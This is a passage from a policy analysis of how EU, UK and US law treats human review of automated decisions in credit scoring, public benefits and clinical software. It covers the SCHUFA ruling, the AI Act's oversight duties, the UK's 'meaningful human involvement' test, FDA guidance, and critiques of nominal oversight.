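The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duties now fall on the scoring company as well as the lender.

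Hamburg's data protection authority responded the same day by comparing credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. In February 2025 the court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a company can't refuse to give one simply by citing trade secrets.

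The SCHUFA ruling doesn't define "strongly", and the share of suggestions that reviewers accept can't show whether they rely strongly on the checker. Even a perfect reviewer would accept nine in ten answers from a checker that is 90 percent accurate. A court would learn more from how reviewers handle wrong suggestions, which can be tested by planting errors. A benefits agency could also argue that its case differs from SCHUFA because it runs both the checker and the review and so can explain both. The EDPS recommends a more cautious approach, though it isn't offering a legal interpretation. It says organizations should presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations.

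Article 22 also applies to selective automation. If the checker decides 700 files alone and caseworkers decide the other 300, the decisions on the 700 are still automated. A European agency would need a law authorizing them, even if this arrangement made fewer errors than having caseworkers decide every file.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

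- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it wrongly gives the provider the duty to make awareness of the bias possible, when the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload and incentives affect how people review. A warning on the screen won't help a caseworker who has twenty seconds per file. Even with more time, awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had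 taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. The Act doesn't name the opposite problem, algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that regulators will struggle to prove that automation bias occurred, partly because nobody may know what the right decision was. Seeded errors would largely solve that problem, because the agency knows the right answer in advance.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier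 want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and there is still time to do that. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

The Act exempts a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. The provider judges for itself whether the system qualifies. A company might therefore describe its eligibility checker as "preparing" files for caseworkers and avoid the duties on risk management, data quality and oversight without changing the software.

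The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close most of this loophole. Under the draft, a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts that together materially influence the decision. A system that makes a specific recommendation about a case wouldn't count as preparatory.

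| What the software does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Detects incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them | Can be exempt |
| Shows the caseworker the relevant legal provisions | Can be exempt |
| Compares finished decisions with past patterns for an audit | Can be exempt |
| Rates documents as "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk |
| Marks a live application "not eligible" for a caseworker to approve | High-risk |

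A system that performs profiling is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of someone's life, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Many systems that assess benefit claims are therefore probably high-risk.

It is less clear how to classify software that looks for mistakes after a caseworker has decided, as in the food assistance simulation. The draft says that flagging errors in finished human work can count as improving it, but also that an improvement shouldn't change anyone's rights or economic position. Correcting a payment does change someone's economic position, so an agency might face more regulation for one of the more promising uses of AI than for software that only sorts documents.

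The guidelines aren't binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. A provider could still avoid the high-risk classification by relabeling its system's output, for example by replacing the words "not eligible" with the applicant's income shown in red. The draft would treat the system as high-risk if this display materially influenced the decision, but the provider makes the first assessment, and an authority would have to discover the effect.

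### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organization can generally automate significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

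These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase. It does require organizations to consider how far profiling determined the decision, and it lets ministers specify what counts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has consulted on guidance. According to Stevens & Bolton's summary, the ICO doesn't count rubber-stamping and requires a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the output, and can challenge or override it.

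Many organizations seem to misjudge whether a person is making their decisions. Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many of the employers had called these tools "decision-support". If the ICO is right, rejected candidates may have gone without safeguards because employers thought a person was deciding.

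Applicants can therefore be worse off with a human review that exists only in name than with openly automated decisions. An agency that acknowledges its decisions are automated must tell applicants so and give them a way to reach a person. If it wrongly believes that its hurried caseworkers are making the decisions, it may do neither.

But a review can be meaningful in law and still make decisions worse. The hasty reviewer from the earlier calculations might have real authority and understand the checker, yet add more errors than they correct. The ICO's criteria, as summarized, cover what the reviewer is able to do but not how well they do it, which affects the error rate.

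The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if an officer approves everything in seconds.

### When the FDA leaves medical software unregulated

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but a similar question determines whether the FDA regulates software that advises clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA guidance issued on January 29, 2026, sets out four conditions from a 2016 law. Software that meets all four isn't a medical device, so its developer doesn't need FDA clearance.

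The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. The first condition rules out eye and breast screening systems, regardless of who reviews their results.

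To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, describe the data behind it, and show which patient details the software's recommendation used and which were missing. This fits the evidence that reviewers caught more mistakes when they could check the reasons for an answer.

The FDA also considers whether there is time to check. It says automation bias increases when someone must act urgently, so software for time-critical decisions can't meet the condition. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts the risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight and smoking history. If the same software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software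 Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance still doesn't define when a decision becomes time-critical.

This test's main weakness is that it assesses the software rather than the review. A developer has to make independent review possible, and the FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but nobody has to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The exemption therefore isn't evidence that a hospital's doctors will catch them. The doctors may have only a minute per patient, and then even a clear explanation will go unread.

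### Ben Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the main case against such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, which the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency that might have hesitated to buy an unreliable checker can buy it and promise that a caseworker will review every answer. The promise reassures the public, and the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

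Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system.

Green somewhat understates how well people can oversee AI. The law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes because they had time and could check the answers. Oversight therefore works in some conditions, which supports the proposal, because an agency should have to show that it has created those conditions. The benefits agency could show this with a silent run and a test on old files before the checker affects anyone.

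The obvious drawback is delay, which also does harm if the new system would reduce errors. A public body should therefore set a deadline for approving or rejecting the system. It should also ask for the same evidence about the existing process. Otherwise, the agency could keep a worse process because nobody has tested it.

A human reviewer can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

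This can happen even when the operator is partly at fault, as in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a woman crossing the road. Its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to address the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

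At the benefits agency, every error that even a careful caseworker misses goes out under the caseworker's name. If managers allowed only three minutes per file, the managers should answer for most of those errors. The agency can make their responsibility harder to evade by recording the caseload, the time allowed and what was on the screen, along with the approver's name. It should also name a senior official responsible for choosing the checker and deciding how staff review its output.

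### Reasons for a human decision that accuracy doesn't measure

Even if the agency proves that its checker makes fewer errors alone than with any reviewer, there may be good reasons to involve a person. Most of them don't require someone to approve every file.

One reason for human review is that people should be able to contest a decision. A family refused because a one-off bonus made its income look too high needs someone who will listen to its explanation and has the power to change the decision. A person who hears objections after the checker has decided can do this. But an appeal helps only those who make one, so the right to contest is a poor substitute for preventing errors. If Checker A wrongly refuses 90 families and a tenth of them appeal, even a perfect appeals office leaves 81 without the food money they were due.

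People may also want a reason they can question. A program can report that the March payslip was over the limit, perhaps more consistently than a caseworker would, but it can't take responsibility for the rule or decide that the rule shouldn't apply to this family. Only someone with legal authority can make an exception, and staff who keep seeing the same injustice can press for a change in policy. This is a reason to send unusual cases to people with the authority to make exceptions, rather than to a caseworker who may only accept or correct the checker's arithmetic.

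Accountability is a weaker reason for reviewing each case, because the official who chose the checker and set the caseload usually had more control over the checker's errors than the caseworker who approved one file. Courts can hold the agency responsible even if no reviewer signed the decision.

The argument from dignity is that a person shouldn't lose something as important as food money without another person considering their situation. Some applicants would care about this even if the decision were the same, but an agency can't assume that everyone does, because others would rather have a correct answer quickly. Nominal review doesn't meet the dignity concern, because the caseworker hasn't considered the applicant's situation.

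An agency could respect applicants' dignity better by having caseworkers speak to the people it is about to refuse. Reviewing 1,000 files at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Checker A refuses 380 of those applicants, so in the same 50 hours caseworkers could call each of them for nearly eight minutes before the letter goes out. The caseworker could explain the reason, ask about the payslip, and perhaps learn information the checker didn't have.
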